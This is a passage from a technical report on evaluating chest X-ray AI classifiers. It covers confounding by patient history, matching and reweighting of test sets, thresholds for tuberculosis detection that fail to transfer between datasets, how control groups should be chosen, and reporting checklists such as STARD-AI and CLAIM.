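Controls can also differ in how strongly a doctor would have suspected the disease before the X-ray. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated this from hospital discharge summaries. They used MIMIC-CXR, which can be linked to patients' medical records, and kept only patients with an earlier admission. For each X-ray, a text classifier used the summaries from earlier admissions to estimate the probability of each of 13 labels, without the image or any notes from the current admission.

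The old notes predicted the new labels with AUROCs of 0.75 for oedema (fluid in the lungs), 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia. Wang, Zhang and Oberst sorted the 20,770 test images by the probability estimated from the notes and scored a DenseNet-121, trained only on images, within each group. Its AUROC for oedema was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated probability and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis it fell from 0.83 to 0.74. The network was therefore worse at distinguishing patients with and without the condition when a doctor would already suspect it.

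Matching, the first of two methods used to break the link between history and diagnosis, paired each diseased image with a control whose estimated probability was nearly the same. The AUROC then fell for all 13 labels, including from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lung.

The second method kept every image but weighted each one by the overall frequency of its label divided by the probability of that label given the patient's notes. Suppose 20% of all images show oedema. A patient with oedema whose probability given the notes was 10% counts twice, and one whose probability was 40% counts half. Cases that were unlikely given the notes count for more, so the notes no longer predict the label. Scores fell less with this method, and the fall was statistically significant for only six labels.

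Both methods remove patient history as a clue, but matching also discards most of the low-risk controls, leaving a test set of mainly high-risk patients. Much of the larger fall with matching is probably because those patients are harder to classify, as sick controls were in the tuberculosis collections. Wang, Zhang and Oberst say they cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the network picks up visible traces of a patient's history. Their results also come from one hospital and exclude anyone without an earlier admission.

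The threshold also affects how sensitivity compares across risk groups. When each group had its own threshold, set to give a specificity of 95%, sensitivity was lower in the high-risk group. With one threshold for everybody, sensitivity was higher in that group, because the network gave high-risk patients higher scores whether or not they had the disease. The single threshold also caused more false alarms among high-risk patients and more missed cases among low-risk patients, the group in which the network best separated patients with the disease from those without it.

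### Moving a threshold to another test set

An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a clinic has to use one. In the tuberculosis audit described earlier, Akhtar and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. For each of the four models, they found the highest threshold that still flagged 95% of the tuberculosis images among the 6,600 TBX11K training images. They applied it unchanged to four other test sets, for 16 transfers in all.

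Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of them. Two of the four belong to OpenCLIP, the model trained on general web images, which reached that sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone. Its specificity was 4% on Shenzhen and 3% on the TBX11K validation set.

The count of four is a little harsh, because the uncertainty range includes 95% in nine of the 12 failures. Specificity varied much more, as shown by the results for CheXficient, the model trained on chest X-rays. Its threshold was 0.033 throughout, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

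| Test set | Prevalence | Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged images that are tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 42% | Healthy | 0.966 | 0.863 | 84% |
| Shenzhen | 51% | Healthy | 0.932 | 0.764 | 80% |
| TBX11K validation | 11% | Half healthy, half sick | 0.930 | 0.159 | 12% |
| VinDr-CXR | 5.5% | 72% with no finding | 0.976 | 0.354 | 8% |

Montgomery has 58 tuberculosis images and 80 controls. CheXficient flags 56 of the 58 and 11 of the 80, so 56 of the 67 flagged images, or 84%, are tuberculosis images. VinDr-CXR has 164 tuberculosis images and 2,836 controls. The model has slightly higher sensitivity here, flagging 160 of the 164, but it also flags about 1,832 controls. Only 160 of the about 1,992 flagged images, or 8%, are tuberculosis images, compared with 5.5% if it had flagged every image.

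Lower prevalence explains part of the drop. If Montgomery had VinDr-CXR's prevalence and CheXficient performed as before, 29% of flagged images would be tuberculosis cases. The rest of the drop, from 29% to 8%, comes from the controls. CheXficient correctly rejected only one of the 210 VinDr-CXR controls with pneumonia and none of the 73 with a lung tumour.

This was not an external test, since VinDr-CXR was among CheXficient's pretraining sources.

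Choosing a new threshold on VinDr-CXR itself would help only slightly. The best threshold that keeps sensitivity at 95% has a specificity of 0.494, and about 10% of the images it flags would be tuberculosis cases. This estimate is optimistic because the threshold was tuned on the test images.

Fixing specificity instead of sensitivity shifts the errors from false positives to missed cases. When Akhtar and colleagues chose thresholds for 95% specificity on TBX11K, 11 of the 16 transfers maintained it, but no model detected more than 45% of the tuberculosis images in any test set. Judging a threshold therefore requires both sensitivity and specificity, along with the disease prevalence in the clinic that will use it.

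### What a test set needs

A test set should start from a clinical question, because the question determines the controls and the threshold. If the classifier is meant to find people who need a sputum test, the test set should consist mostly of healthy people and the threshold should give high sensitivity. A classifier meant to tell tuberculosis from pneumonia on a ward should be tested on patients with pneumonia as well. Stating the question is easy, though it narrows the claim, and agreeing on who counts as diseased can take work. Harkness and colleagues found no standard definition of a COVID-19 X-ray and had to consult a radiologist, a respiratory physician and a cancer doctor. Even with a clear question, researchers still need to check that the images suit it.

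The controls should include patients with the diseases that doctors confuse with the target disease, each labelled with their specific diagnosis. This is difficult because such patients are scarce. VinDr-CXR's 3,000 test images include only two with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, too few to analyse. With 73 lung tumour controls, CheXficient's AUROC against tumours could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.44.

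Diseased patients and controls should come from the same places, to avoid source confounding, and preferably from the same period. Early in an outbreak, this means waiting until each hospital has enough patients of both kinds, and it usually leaves fewer images than merging collections would. Matching by hospital also cannot make the two groups alike within a hospital. The UK database drew on many hospitals, but Harkness and colleagues counted every image from before 2019 as a control, so an image's date helps predict its label. The beam entered through the front in 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the controls. By the formula for a hospital-only rule, a rule based only on this view would score 0.59.

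Matching patients on age and view reduces such differences. In *Apples-to-apples*, Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025) measured how much age and sex contribute to differences in the frequency of findings between the CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 datasets. They reweighted CheXpert so that each of ten groups, five age bands for each sex, had the same share as in ChestX-ray14. This reduced the gap in fluid around the lung, which was more common in CheXpert, from 28.1 to 19.0 percentage points. Across five findings, age and sex explained about 25% to 40% of the gaps.

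Matching by discarding images shrinks the test set. Reweighting keeps every image but gives a few unusual patients heavy weight, which makes the score less certain. Both methods can balance only recorded factors, and both change the test population. Patients too ill to stand are more likely to have pneumonia, for example, and matching removes that information by design. Matching is the right way to test what a classifier detects in the lungs, but the score does not describe its performance on an ordinary ward.

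The test should also include a baseline that does not use visible signs of disease, such as a classifier trained on images with the lungs hidden or a rule based only on the hospital. Wang, Zhang and Oberst's text classifier is another such baseline, and it scored 0.71 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.88 for the image network. Adding a baseline requires one more training run, or only a calculation if the counts are available. A high baseline score does not prove that the classifier uses the same clue. A spectrum effect also remains possible if the baseline scores low.

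Finally, researchers should report a separate score against each group of controls. This takes little extra work once the controls have diagnoses, and a hospital can then use the averaging formula to estimate the AUROC for its own mix of patients. The scores for small groups will be uncertain, and there will be no separate scores for groups that nobody labelled, such as the patients with chest drains.

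None of these measures will reveal poor labels. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, the same classifiers, tested on the same patients, ranked differently depending on whether the labels came from the images or the written reports. For some findings, the best classifier under one set of labels failed under the other.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Guidelines for medical research already cover some of this information. STARD 2015, the general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on the distribution of alternative diagnoses among people without the disease. The item appears in the completed checklist of *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 skin cancer study.

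An AI version followed in 2025. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes a consensus process with more than 240 participants that added or modified 18 items. A completed copy, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, shows that the item on alternative diagnoses remains. Researchers must also report how severe the disease was, any treatment between the AI test and the reference test, and whether the dataset has the mix of disease expected among the intended patients. They must explain their choice of threshold, say whether they fixed it in advance, and describe how any external test set differs from the training data.

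A study that follows STARD-AI would therefore disclose most of the problems in this report. If every control was healthy, the item on alternative diagnoses would show it, and the item on treatment should prompt researchers to mention chest drains. But the guideline covers only reporting, so a study with a badly designed test set can still comply. It does not require researchers to draw both classes from the same hospitals, test a baseline whose input excludes signs of the disease, or report a separate score for each control group. A reader would learn how many controls had pneumonia but might not learn how the classifier performed on them.

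The main checklist for AI in medical imaging, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), is less specific about controls. Its 44 items include the clinical question, how well the data suit the intended use, systematic differences between the training and test sets, external testing, an analysis of misclassified cases, and the patients' clinical characteristics, but not the controls' diagnoses.

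Researchers often cite these checklists without completing them. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers. Of these, 12 (10%) supplied a completed CLAIM checklist, and 70 (59%) claimed some adherence without providing one. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.
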